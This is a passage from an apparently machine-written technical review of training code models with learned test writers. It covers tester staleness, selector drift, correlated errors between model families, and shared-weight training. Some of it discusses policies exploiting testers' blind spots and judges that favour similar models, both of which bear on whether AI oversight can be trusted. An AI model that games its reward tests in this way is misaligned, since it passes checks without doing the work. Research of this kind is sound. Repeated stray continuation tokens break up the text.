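| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

Rewarding only soundness worked better here than in *Code-A1*, where it led to trivial tests. The required number of tests may have helped, but the run was short.

In the full schedule, the tester first trained for 50 steps, by which time its discrimination score had stopped improving. The policy then trained for 330 steps against the frozen tester. Finally, the tester trained for another 170 steps against the improved policy.

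The tester's detection rate, the share of all sampled programs that fail at least one of its sound tests, was 0.63 after the first phase. The same tester's rate fell to 0.37 against the improved policy. Retraining the tester raised it to about 0.45.

### How much of the fall was staleness?

The detection rate counts correct programs as undetected, so it equals (1 − p)(1 − m), where p is the share of programs that are correct and m is the share of faulty programs that the tester misses. It falls both when the policy writes more correct programs, which is the purpose of training, and when the tester misses more of the faulty ones.

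The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of each contribution. On the evaluation tasks, about 7% of the untrained policy's programs were correct, as the reported gains from choosing among 32 programs imply. After training, the figure was 15.3%. Assuming that these accuracies apply to the programs used to measure detection, the miss rates are:

| Policy | Tester | Detection rate | Correct programs | Estimated miss rate |
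|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | after first phase | 0.63 | 7% | 33% |
| Trained | unchanged | 0.37 | 15% | 56% |
| Trained | retrained | 0.45 | 15% | 47% |

If the miss rate had stayed at 33%, the detection rate would have fallen only to about 0.57. By this estimate, the increase in correct programs explains about a fifth of the fall, and the higher miss rate explains the rest.

The miss rate m rises when programs exploit the tester's blind spots, but also when programs improve and are wrong on only a few unusual inputs, which makes them harder to catch. A higher m therefore doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit the tester. Lee and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of improvement, with the policy's programs having become harder to distinguish from reference solutions.

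The policy did not change while the tester retrained, so the rise in detection rate from 0.37 to 0.45 must come from better tests. In about 7 of every 100 programs, on balance, the retrained tester caught a fault that the old one had missed. The old tester missed at least this many, because the retrained tester misses some faults too. Retraining restored a little under a third of the detection rate lost during the policy's training. The rest of the loss comes from newly correct programs and from faults that neither version of the tester catches.

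Some of the tester's improvement may have come from more training rather than from the new programs. Its learning rate was also five times as high in the last phase as in the first. A control run that continued training against the old policy's programs at the higher rate would separate these explanations. The retrained tester was also better at judging programs by models it had not trained against, including GPT-4o. Across four models, its accuracy in choosing among 32 programs rose by about 0.9 points. Some of what it learned was therefore general skill at writing tests. A third round of training brought no notable further gain.

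The frozen tester remained useful even as it became stale. The policy trained against it reached 15.3% accuracy, close to the 15.9% of a policy trained on human-written tests, while a policy trained on GPT-4o's tests stayed below 12%. A tester trained to find faults for only 50 steps was good enough to guide the policy for 330 steps, even as the tester's detection rate fell by 40%.

After both rounds, the tester's suites led to a correct choice among Qwen3-8B's programs 14.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the untrained tester, 13.7% for GPT-4.1 and 21.0% for human-written tests. Lee and colleagues also compared their method with CURE, which trains one shared model, using the same 7B starting model and 4,500 tasks. UTRL's tester led to the right choice 14.1% of the time and CURE's 9.7%. Keeping up with an improving policy can't explain this lead, because UTRL's tester trained for only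 one round here, against a policy that did not change. The methods also differed in what their testers learned to write (whole suites for UTRL, single tests for CURE) and in the trusted data they relied on.

### A frozen tester in code translation

The UTRL experiments did not include a second policy trained with the tester frozen throughout, so it is unknown how much never updating the tester would harm the policy. *Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for QiMeng-MuPa, a system that translates between C, an ordinary programming language, and CUDA, which runs programs on graphics processors.

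The system has two models, a translator and a tester, both starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In each round, the translator translates a large collection of functions and the tester writes inputs for them. The system runs each original function and its translation on the same inputs, and keeps the pair only if all the outputs match. It then fine-tunes both models on what it has kept. This is repeated supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but it raises the same question about what happens if the tester stays fixed while the translator improves.

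The original function supplies the expected outputs, so the tester only needs to choose inputs. The table shows how many pairs the system kept in each round, combining those that started from C with those that started from CUDA.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models updated | 3,218 | 5,061 | 8,253 | 10,563 |
| Tester frozen | 3,218 | 4,683 | 5,111 | 5,809 |
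| Translator frozen | 3,218 | 3,751 | 4,395 | 5,625 |

By the fourth round, the version with a frozen tester had kept only 55% as many pairs as the full system. Its share of correct translations was also 5.72 percentage points lower. The full system raised that share from 56.24% to 85.15%, so freezing the tester eliminated roughly a fifth of the gain.

However, this frozen tester probably held the translator back by rejecting correct translations rather than accepting faulty ones. Many of its inputs did not compile or made the program crash, for example because an array had the wrong length. The system then discarded the pair even if the translation was correct. Ke and colleagues measured the updated tester mainly by how often its inputs were valid, which does not show whether it became better at exposing faults.

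The training method could even encourage easy inputs, because the tester learns only from inputs on which the translation matched the original, never from those that exposed a difference. A growing number of accepted pairs could therefore reflect weaker tests as well as better translations. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence because they come from 233 separate pairs of functions with tests written by GPT-4. The translator improved on these, so any weakening of the tester's inputs did not cancel the benefit of more valid data.

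### A frozen verifier in mathematics

Freezing did much more harm in TTRL-CoCoV, a mathematics system trained without any correct answers, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes. One model both solves problems and checks proposed answers, so the solver and verifier share weights.

The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the system measures what share of them give the most common answer. If the share is at least 60%, the system treats that answer as correct and also uses it to train the verifier. Between 40% and 60%, it uses the most common answer without verification. Below 40%, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers by substituting each back into the problem eight times. The system accepts the candidates that pass more than half of these checks and uses the most common of them as the correct answer. If none passes,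 it skips the problem.

To test whether the verifier needs to change, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the verifier frozen. Performance fell on all five benchmarks they compared. The next table gives the results on AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Version | Accuracy of one attempt | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Trained, verifier frozen | 9.8% | 28.8% |
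| Trained, both roles updated | 18.2% | 47.0% |

With a frozen verifier, training raised single-attempt accuracy by only 2.0 points instead of 10.4. The chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts fell below its level before training, so the model's solutions had become less varied.

The verifier's error rate on the solver's answers also rose during training, to more than 0.35. If the verifier's weights did not change, the rise must come from changes in the answers it judged, which is staleness in the strict sense. When training updated both the solver and the verifier, the error rate fell to almost zero.

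It is unclear whether the verifier stayed fixed. Li and colleagues describe a static verifier whose ability remained at the level of the base model, but they label the experiment "w/o verifier update". If the solver and verifier share weights, training only the solver could still change the verifier. Part of the damage could then be a side effect of training on solutions, as with the shared image judge that Chen and Pan studied. Using a separate frozen copy as the verifier would rule this out.

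The difference between the two ablations fits the earlier contrast between learned judges and executed tests. In QiMeng-MuPa, a program supplies the right outputs, so a poor tester mostly wastes data. In TTRL-CoCoV, the verifier determines which answer counts as correct on the hardest problems, so its errors can train the solver towards wrong answers. The mathematics figures are therefore a poor guide to results with executed tests that a reference solution has checked, but are more relevant to systems in which a model must supply the expected outputs unaided.

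### Selector drift in *ZeroCoder*

In *ZeroCoder*, the policy and tester share weights, so both change during training. But the *selector*, the rule for deciding from the pass-and-fail matrix which programs are probably correct, stays fixed.

Fan and colleagues tried three such rules. MaxPass chooses the programs that pass the most tests, which works if enough of the tests are reliable. CodeT groups programs with identical results and chooses the group with the strongest agreement between programs and tests. B4 estimates which combination of correct programs and sound tests best explains the matrix, using two numbers set in advance. One reflects how rarely faulty programs are expected to pass unsound tests, and the other gives more weight to larger groups of agreeing programs.

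Each rule depends on assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, and training can make those assumptions wrong. The assumption that faulty programs rarely pass unsound tests is particularly doubtful when one model writes both, because the model may make the same mistake in each.

Fan and colleagues measured the problem by running the official tests on the programs that each rule selected for 300 training problems at successive checkpoints. The share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated, and for some fixed rules it increased during training. They call this *selector drift*. It resembles the staleness of a frozen tester, because in both cases a fixed standard becomes less accurate as the programs change.

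Their remedy is to use ten labelled problems to adjust B4 before every training step. The current model writes programs and tests for these problems, and the system tries 80 combinations of B4's two numbers. It keeps the combination that most often selects a program that passes the trusted tests. This takes 11.4 seconds of a 574-second step, or 2%. Using 50 or 100 labelled problems made little difference.

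The table gives average coding scores when all the rules had access to the same ten labelled problems. The fixed rules used them only as extra training data. The last column shows the result of training with trusted solutions and tests for every problem.

| Model | Untrained | Fixed rules | Recalibrated rule | Trusted answers throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0% | 18.8–19.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
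| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 32.5–33.8% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7% | 35.0–37.4% | 42.2% | 43.2% |

The recalibrated rule beat the other rules on all three models, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the 7B model, one fixed version of B4 scored 39.8% without labelled problems and 37.1% with them. Extra correct data should not reduce the score, so chance could account for differences of two or three points. Recalibration also had 80 settings to choose from, while Fan and colleagues tried only two fixed settings of B4. Choosing the best setting once, before training, might have produced part of the gain. A run calibrated only once would show how much of the gain comes from recalibrating as the model changes.

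In some runs, Fan and colleagues trained the models only to write code. They also blame the poor coding results of these runs on a tester that doesn't improve. The 7B model's coding score fell from 34.7% to 31.1% with fixed tests and to 32.9% with new ones. The other two models also ended slightly below their starting scores.

Staleness is only one possible explanation for these losses. In these runs, a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, and unsound tests were not filtered out using a reference solution. Even before training, only 17.5% of the 1.5B model's tests on LiveCodeBench had the right output. The results show that untrained testers can be harmful without a check on soundness, but not that the testers became less useful as the policy improved.

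### What a refresh adds

A *refresh* updates the tester, its stored tests or the rule that interprets them. It helps mainly when it adds evidence that the old tester lacked.

| Refresh | New evidence | New tie to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen tester writes more tests | none beyond new random choices | none |
| The tester receives a copy of the policy's latest weights | whatever the policy has learned, including its errors | recent training history |
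| The judge retrains on its own labels, as in Chen and Pan's refreshes | current outputs, but no independent verdicts | the judge's errors on the policy's outputs become training data |
| The tester retrains against current programs, as in UTRL | current faults, confirmed by reference solutions | the policy's programs shape what the tester learns |
| The selector is adjusted, as in *ZeroCoder* | results on ten labelled problems | none beyond the weights already shared |

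Copying the policy into the tester is a simple way to keep their abilities level, but it also copies every mistake the policy has learned since the last copy, which restores some of the dependence that freezing was meant to remove. Using labels from the judge itself does not solve the problem either, as Chen and Pan's image experiment showed when its refreshes weakened.

UTRL's refresh adds the policy's new faults and the reference solution's check on each test, neither of which the old tester had. The tester's weights stay separate and its reward still rises when programs fail, so it isn't rewarded for agreeing with the policy. But it now depends on the current policy for the faults it trains on, and may lose the ability to catch older ones. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues protect against this with a store of past failures, which keeps old tests in the policy's reward.

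Other systems update their testers far more often. *Code-A1* trains its tester throughout the run, and Xu and colleagues supply their shared tester with programs from a rolling buffer of the policy's recent work. Frequent updates keep the tester working on current faults, but they also keep changing the standard, so rewards from different stages of training are hard to compare. In Lee and colleagues' long phases, the standard stays fixed for hundreds of steps, but the detection rate falls during that time. They tested only one schedule for the 4B model, so their results do not show how often a tester should be retrained.

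A designer can also refresh the tests without retraining a test writer. *EvolveCoder* (2026) builds a dataset by revising each test suite over several rounds against candidate programs, keeping tests that help distinguish the programs. Both of the test-writing methods it compares produced fewer new tests in later rounds. The paper interprets this as the suites converging on more targeted tests, but a model may also stop producing new tests because it can't generate any that differ from its earlier ones.

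*Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) shows that a suite can miss many faults even after a program passes every test in it. In the paper, an AI agent adds features to a program that predicts how a computer network will behave. For one feature, the program at first failed 100 of 316 prepared scenarios, and the agent repaired it until it passed them all. In every run, a test-generating model then read the repaired code and devised scenarios that the original set had not covered, and the program failed some of them. Refreshing the tests in this way can therefore be useful even when no weights change. The paper also warns that the program may still contain faults when the generator finds no more failures.

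The number of new failures is therefore an unreliable signal for when to stop refreshing. The share of passing programs that fail trusted tests kept out of training is a more direct signal. In the invented example, this share rises from 17% to 29%. To notice that change with reasonable confidence, a designer would need a random sample of roughly 100 passing programs at each check, which would make the difference about twice its standard error.

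## Test writers from a different model family

Separate weights do not help if both models misread a task in the same way. If both read "at most n" as "less than n", as Chauhan and colleagues' model did, the tester's expected outputs will match the policy's faulty programs, and its tests will reject correct ones. This happens even if the tester is frozen or has its own reward. Models that learned from the same data are more likely to share such misreadings, which is the main reason to take the tester from another family.

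What counts as a model family is partly a choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of models that check solutions, distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of models in its family and those of models in other families. It puts the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in separate families because they often behave differently. But both versions share the same pretraining, so a designer worried that the test writer and the solver will misread a problem in the same way would do better to count them as one family.

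### How shared errors hide faults

Two models have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same tasks, or give the same wrong answers, more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

In an invented example, a policy misreads a requirement in 20 of every 100 tasks. A tester from the same family shares the misreading in 60% of those cases, so the fault goes unseen in 12 tasks. An outside tester shares it in 35% of them, so the fault goes unseen in 7. If each model makes this misreading in a share p or q of all tasks, and both make it in a share b, the correlation is

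φ = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

If p and q are both 0.2, independent models would share the misreading in 4 of 100 tasks, and φ would be 0. The outside tester's φ is 0.19, and the same-family tester's is 0.5.

The 60% and 35% each combine two things: how often the tester also gets the task wrong when the policy does, and how often the two then make the same mistake. Suppose the same-family tester is wrong in 75% of these cases and makes the same mistake in 80% of those, while the figures for the outside tester are 70% and 50%. The 20 tasks then divide as follows:

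| Tester | Same misreading | Different mistake | Right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Outside family | 7 | 7 | 6 |

When the test writer misreads a task the same way the policy does, its tests reward the wrong programs. If it makes a different mistake, every program usually fails and the policy learns nothing from the task. The policy can learn to correct its error only if the test writer reads the task correctly and some of the policy's programs avoid the error. The outside test writer here prevents harm on five tasks but gives a useful signal on only one more.

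A test writer from a different model family is less useful when a reference solution corrects the expected outputs. In that case, a misreading shared by the test writer and the model writing the code can hide faults only by affecting which inputs are tested.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the versions produce. Early reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently.

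*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

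About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. A programmer who forgets a case when writing the program will probably forget it when writing tests too. Using two universities did not prevent such overlaps, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

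Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults may be the most likely to survive debugging and testing. Reinforcement learning similarly leaves the faults that the tester misses. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused the critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors in a million cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

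Among the 21 programs with failures, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). These counts imply that 16 of the programs all failed on the same inputs. Four of the five systems ran models from one developer, so changing the developer often made no difference.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.2. A tester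 that makes the same mistake would write the wrong expected output for this input, or only use triangles where the two circles are the same.

Codex, which ran OpenAI's models, was the exception. None of its 11 accepted programs failed in the million cases, while every other system produced at least one program that did. A tester from another model family can therefore catch a widespread mistake, but only if its own family doesn't make it.

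Majority voting, including Wu and colleagues' vote on expected outputs, has the same limitation. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst groups still failed in 419 cases, because at least two members shared the fault.

### How much a different model helps

The missile program is a single task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 contest problems and 12 models, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen models. If one program fails F_i of T tests and another fails F_j, independence predicts that they will share

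E = F_i·F_j / T

failures. For example, programs that fail 6 and 5 of 30 tests should share one failure on average. The researchers subtracted E from the actual number of shared failures and divided the result by its standard deviation, so that a score of 0 means independence.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, so the correlation was stronger on the inputs a good tester most needs to get right. Pairs from different models scored lower than pairs from the same model, but only by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases.

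Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting among three programs improved reliability, compared with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from the same model achieved 27% of that gain, and programs from a mix of models achieved 44%. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%, so it also matters which models are mixed.

These figures compare one model with several rather than one family with several, so Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder count as different models. The score also treats all tests of the same kind as equally difficult, so some of the correlation may come from tests that are hard for every program.

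Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities such as the size of a grid instead of its layout. A tester that makes this mistake might expose some of the faulty programs by chance and miss others.

### The same wrong answer from different developers

*TestGenEval*, a test-writing benchmark from 2024, found that models from the same family tend to solve the same tasks. This doesn't mean they make identical mistakes, because models that fail on the same task may still give different answers.

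*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. It was 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard whose questions had more answer choices, compared with 13% by chance.

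On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. By these estimates, two unrelated models of average accuracy agree on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong, and two models that share both developer and architecture agree on about 54%. Choosing an unrelated model would therefore remove only about a third of the agreement above chance. On HELM, which had no architecture data, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

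Having different developers is also weak evidence that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

The same study shows that when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others, the judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A test writer that supplies expected outputs without a reference solution is prone to the same errors.

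*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found similar favouritism in models that judged written answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Overall, the nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

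They also fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors differed more from those of the smaller model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. This supports using a dissimilar tester, but the models learned from labels, not from test results. The smaller models had also been trained for each task and were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the larger models were before fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about a tester that is weaker than its policy.

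Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models. If the trend holds for code, test writers from a different family will become less independent as models improve. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs had less in common with those of other models. The results are hard to compare because Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with many weak ones, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether capable code models are converging on the same mistakes.

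### Outside test writers in *AceCoder* and *EvolveCoder*

Developers often use an outside model to write tests simply because it is capable and available. In *ACECODER*, Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the tests, then removed those that a program by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct failed. That model comes from the same family as their policies. If its program misreads a task the same way the policy does, the filter drops the tests that would expose the mistake and keeps those that agree with the misreading. Such a filter can undo much of the benefit of an outside tester, though a larger model like this one may misread fewer tasks than the policy.

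*EvolveCoder* uses a similar first step but a looser filter. GPT-4.1-mini, also from OpenAI, rewrites each problem and writes about 20 tests. Eight models then write eight programs each. Five of the models are Qwen3 models, and the others are MiMo-7B-RL, Phi-4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so six of the eight are Qwen-based.

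In each of three further rounds, a model receives the problem, five of the programs and their test results. With one prompt, it writes 20 more tests meant to make the best programs fail. With another, it writes 20 meant to separate programs with similar results, so that at least one passes and at least one fails. The paper does not name the model that writes these later tests, so its family is unknown.

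With no reference solution to check expected outputs against, the system drops tests that fewer than 10% of the 64 programs pass, on the assumption that these tests are probably wrong. Suppose all 40 Qwen3 programs misread the problem in the same way and the other 24 do not. Those 24 programs pass a test with the correct expected output, so the system keeps it, whereas a filter that relied on a single Qwen program would have removed it. But the system also keeps a test based on the misreading, because the 40 Qwen3 programs pass it.

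The share of sampled programs that passed every test fell from 43.80% with the original tests to 31.22% after the third round. This means the tests became harder to pass, though some may have been harder because they were wrong. The paper acknowledges that it has no guarantee of correctness and relies on the training results, which it reports for Qwen3-4B:

| Tests used for training | Tests per problem | Average benchmark score |
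|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 44.8 |
| Original tests | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| After round 3 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The original tests account for 1.8 of the 4.2 points gained, and the later rounds for the other 2.4. *EvolveCoder* has no control in which a Qwen model writes the tests under the same conditions, so its results do not show that using another model family helped. The later rounds also tripled the number of tests and targeted mistakes in a set of programs, some of which Qwen3-4B had written. A Qwen model given the same programs might have written tests that helped as much.

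### Testing a verifier on repairs by other systems

Researchers can also look for family-specific blind spots by running one tester on faults from different sources. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* does this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that repairs code and writes tests for its repairs. During reinforcement learning, the model earned reward when its tests rejected incorrect repairs, including deliberately altered copies of its own repairs. The paper measured what share of faulty programs the model's tests rejected at three stages of training.

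| Source of the faulty programs | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| New kinds of alteration | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Alterations by a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by independent systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

Training raised the rejection rate from 72% to 91% on familiar alterations and from 51% to 74% on failed repairs from independent systems, so what the model learned carried over well to faults written by others. The trained tester's lower rate on the real repairs probably reflects their difficulty rather than specialization in the faults it trained on, since the untrained model's rate fell even further. The trained model's tests still accepted 78% of correct alternatives in the last group, so it was not rejecting everything.

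This evidence is about new faults rather than a new tester. To show that a tester is especially likely to miss its own family's mistakes, an experiment would have to compare the tester's results on that family's repairs with its results on equally subtle repairs by other models. The table does not separate the two groups of repairs.

The same paper also varied which model wrote the altered programs for training:

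| Source of alterations beyond simple rules | Repairs correct at first attempt | Altered programs rejected in a new set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 66% |
| Untuned model of the policy's size | 41.1% | 71% |
| Model from the policy's family | 41.9% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0% | 85% |

Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, beat the model from the policy's own family by 1.1 points in correct repairs, or about three of the 270 test problems, but it was also the stronger model. Claude wrote faults for the tester to catch, while the Qwen policy still wrote the tests.

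### Family and ability in reward training

GPT-4o's tests were no better than a small Qwen tester's as a source of rewards for Qwen policies in *Code-A1*, and clearly worse in Lee and colleagues' experiment. But both Qwen testers had extra training in writing tests, which could have outweighed any disadvantage of sharing a family with the policy.

None of these studies trains the same policy with equally capable testers from its own family and from another. Matching ability exactly would be difficult, but an experiment could avoid the need by using two families, A and B, as both policies and testers. Let S_AB be the improvement of a policy from family A when a tester from family B writes the tests. The benefit of crossing families is then

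(S_AB + S_BA) − (S_AA + S_BB)

Each policy and each tester appears once in each sum, so a better tester raises both. If the result is positive over several training runs, the mixed pairs did better than the abilities of the four models can explain. Running the experiment with and without a reference solution would also show whether the benefit comes from different expected outputs or different inputs.

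### How training wears away independence

A test writer from another family may become less independent over time, because developers often train models on other families' outputs, as with the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model in *EvolveCoder*. This can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to avoid confusing such copying with a general trend, but this does not rule out training on another developer's outputs.

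Staleness has the same effect. In the invented example, the outside tester at first shares 7 of the policy's 20 misreadings, or 35%. If training corrects 6 of the 13 that the tester doesn't share, 14 remain and the tester shares half of them.

The policy can also learn the tester's misreadings, because a wrong expected output rewards any program that makes the same mistake. Every outside tester introduces some errors that the policy did not have before, and a weaker tester introduces more.

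This is why a weaker outside tester can lose more in accuracy than it gains in independence. Suppose the same-family tester writes wrong tests for 4 of the 80 tasks that the policy reads correctly, and the outside tester for 16. Adding the 5 and 6 right readings from the earlier table gives 81 tasks with sound tests for the same-family tester and 70 for the outside tester. The outside tester hides five fewer faults but writes sound tests for 11 fewer tasks. In practice, the outside tester CodeRM-8B has done worse than tests that a policy wrote for itself.

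Using a weaker test writer from another model family does less harm when a reference solution corrects its wrong expected outputs. Its choice of inputs then matters most, specifically whether it picks ones that the policy's own family would overlook.

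## What code and test writing gain and lose from shared weights

TCS, which uses one model to write both the programs and the tests, produced the tests that did better than CodeRM-8B's. Sharing weights ties the tester to the policy, but it may also let each skill improve the other.

### Why one model might do better

A good test targets a mistake that a plausible program would make, so learning to write tests may also teach a model to avoid such mistakes. In the largest-number task, a model that has learned to test programs on all-negative lists may be less likely to start from `best = 0`.

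Learning to code may help with tests in turn, because a model that can solve a task can more easily work out the expected outputs. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between models' coding ability and the accuracy of their tests. The correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show that training one model to code will improve its tests. Fan and colleagues' Qwen3-4B got worse at writing tests when they trained it only on code.

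A single model also saves the memory a second would occupy (about 14 GB for the weights of a 7B model at 16-bit precision). The time saved can be small. In *ZeroCoder*, running programs took 83% of each training step, while generating programs and tests took 6% and updating the weights took 9%. Even if a second model doubled the generation and update times, a step would take about 15% longer.

Using one model does not always take less compute overall, either. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, Huang, Du and Snoek (2026) trained a 2B model to alter image captions, judge whether they fit the image, and repair them. This took 88 GPU-hours. Training the same model on a larger model's judgments took 73, including the time to produce the judgments, because it needed only about a fifth as much generated text.

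### How TCS trains one model in two roles

Xu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on TACO, a collection of programming-contest problems. They kept 6,318 of its 25,433 problems, each with at least 50 tests and a submitted solution that passes them all. That solution serves as the reference.

Every training batch mixes the two roles. In the code role, a program receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the dataset's tests and 0 otherwise. In the test role, the model receives the task and one of its own recent programs, and writes one test that might expose an error. These programs come from a rolling buffer, which drops a program once the model has written tests for it or after a set number of steps.

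The test role's reward changes partway through:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the buffer | any that run | those that run but fail a dataset test |
| A test earns 1 if | its output matches the reference solution's | its output matches and the program fails |
| Steps, 1.5B model | 200 | 250 |
| Steps, 7B model | 40 | 160 |

In both stages, a test earns no reward if it copies an example from the task description. Training switches to the second stage when about 75% of the tests are sound. In the second stage, a program also counts as failing if it crashes or runs out of time on the test.

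One of the paper's examples is a card game in which a player puts a card on the table and may then take a lower card. The model wrote 32 programs, and three passed all the public tests. One of the three wrongly made taking a card compulsory. The model then wrote a test in which the first player can't take a card on the first turn but still wins, and this test eliminated two of the three programs, leaving the only correct one. The test's expected output was right even though the model misapplied the rules in its reasoning, which can sometimes happen by luck when there are only two possible winners.

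A program enters the second-stage buffer only if it fails a dataset test, so the tester never trains on faults that the dataset misses. Requiring at least 50 tests per problem should make such faults less common.

More importantly, the tests generated in TCS never affect the reward for the programs, so co-adaptation could not increase that reward. The success of TCS therefore doesn't show that a shared tester is safe when its tests do set the policy's reward.

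### When the tests choose the right program

After training, the model uses its tests to choose among N of its programs. It writes M tests for each program, runs every program on all K = N·M tests, and picks the one that passes the most. Xu and colleagues analyse how often this rule picks a faulty program, using two probabilities:

- α, the *soundness error*, is the probability that a test has the wrong expected output.
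- δ, the *counterexample rate*, is the probability that a test is sound and a faulty program fails it, for whichever faulty program is hardest to catch.

As in the analysis of CURE, each test can change a correct program's lead over a faulty one by at most 1. On average, the lead grows by at least δ − α per test. If δ is greater than α, the tests are independent and at least one program is correct, the probability of choosing a faulty program is at most

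(N − 1) · e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The factor N − 1 allows for up to N − 1 faulty rivals. The first training stage is meant to lower α, and the second to raise δ.

With 16 programs, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, 183 tests bring this bound below 5%. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, 46 are enough, because doubling the difference between δ and α cuts the number of tests needed to a quarter.

The main experiments used one test per program, which is too few for the bound to guarantee much. With 16 programs and 16 tests, the bound falls below 1 only if δ − α is more than 0.58. If a quarter of the tests are unsound, as they are at the switch between stages, δ − α can't exceed 0.5.

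The analysis is more cautious than the one for CURE, because it counts every unsound test against the correct program, including those that the faulty program also fails. But it also assumes independent tests and can't help with a fault that the tester always misses. In practice, writing four tests per program instead of one raised the 7B model's accuracy from 35.35% to 36.43% on TACO and from 48.79% to 50.53% on LiveCodeBench.

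### Results for the 7B model

The next table gives the share of correct programs from a single attempt and after choosing one of 16 programs on TACO or 32 on LiveCodeBench. The reward model is a separate 7B model that scores programs without running them. The fine-tuned version was trained on stored programs and tests that a 32B model wrote for the same problems TCS used. No method used public tests to choose a program.

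| 7B model | Single attempt, TACO / LiveCodeBench | Chosen by reward model | Chosen by own tests |
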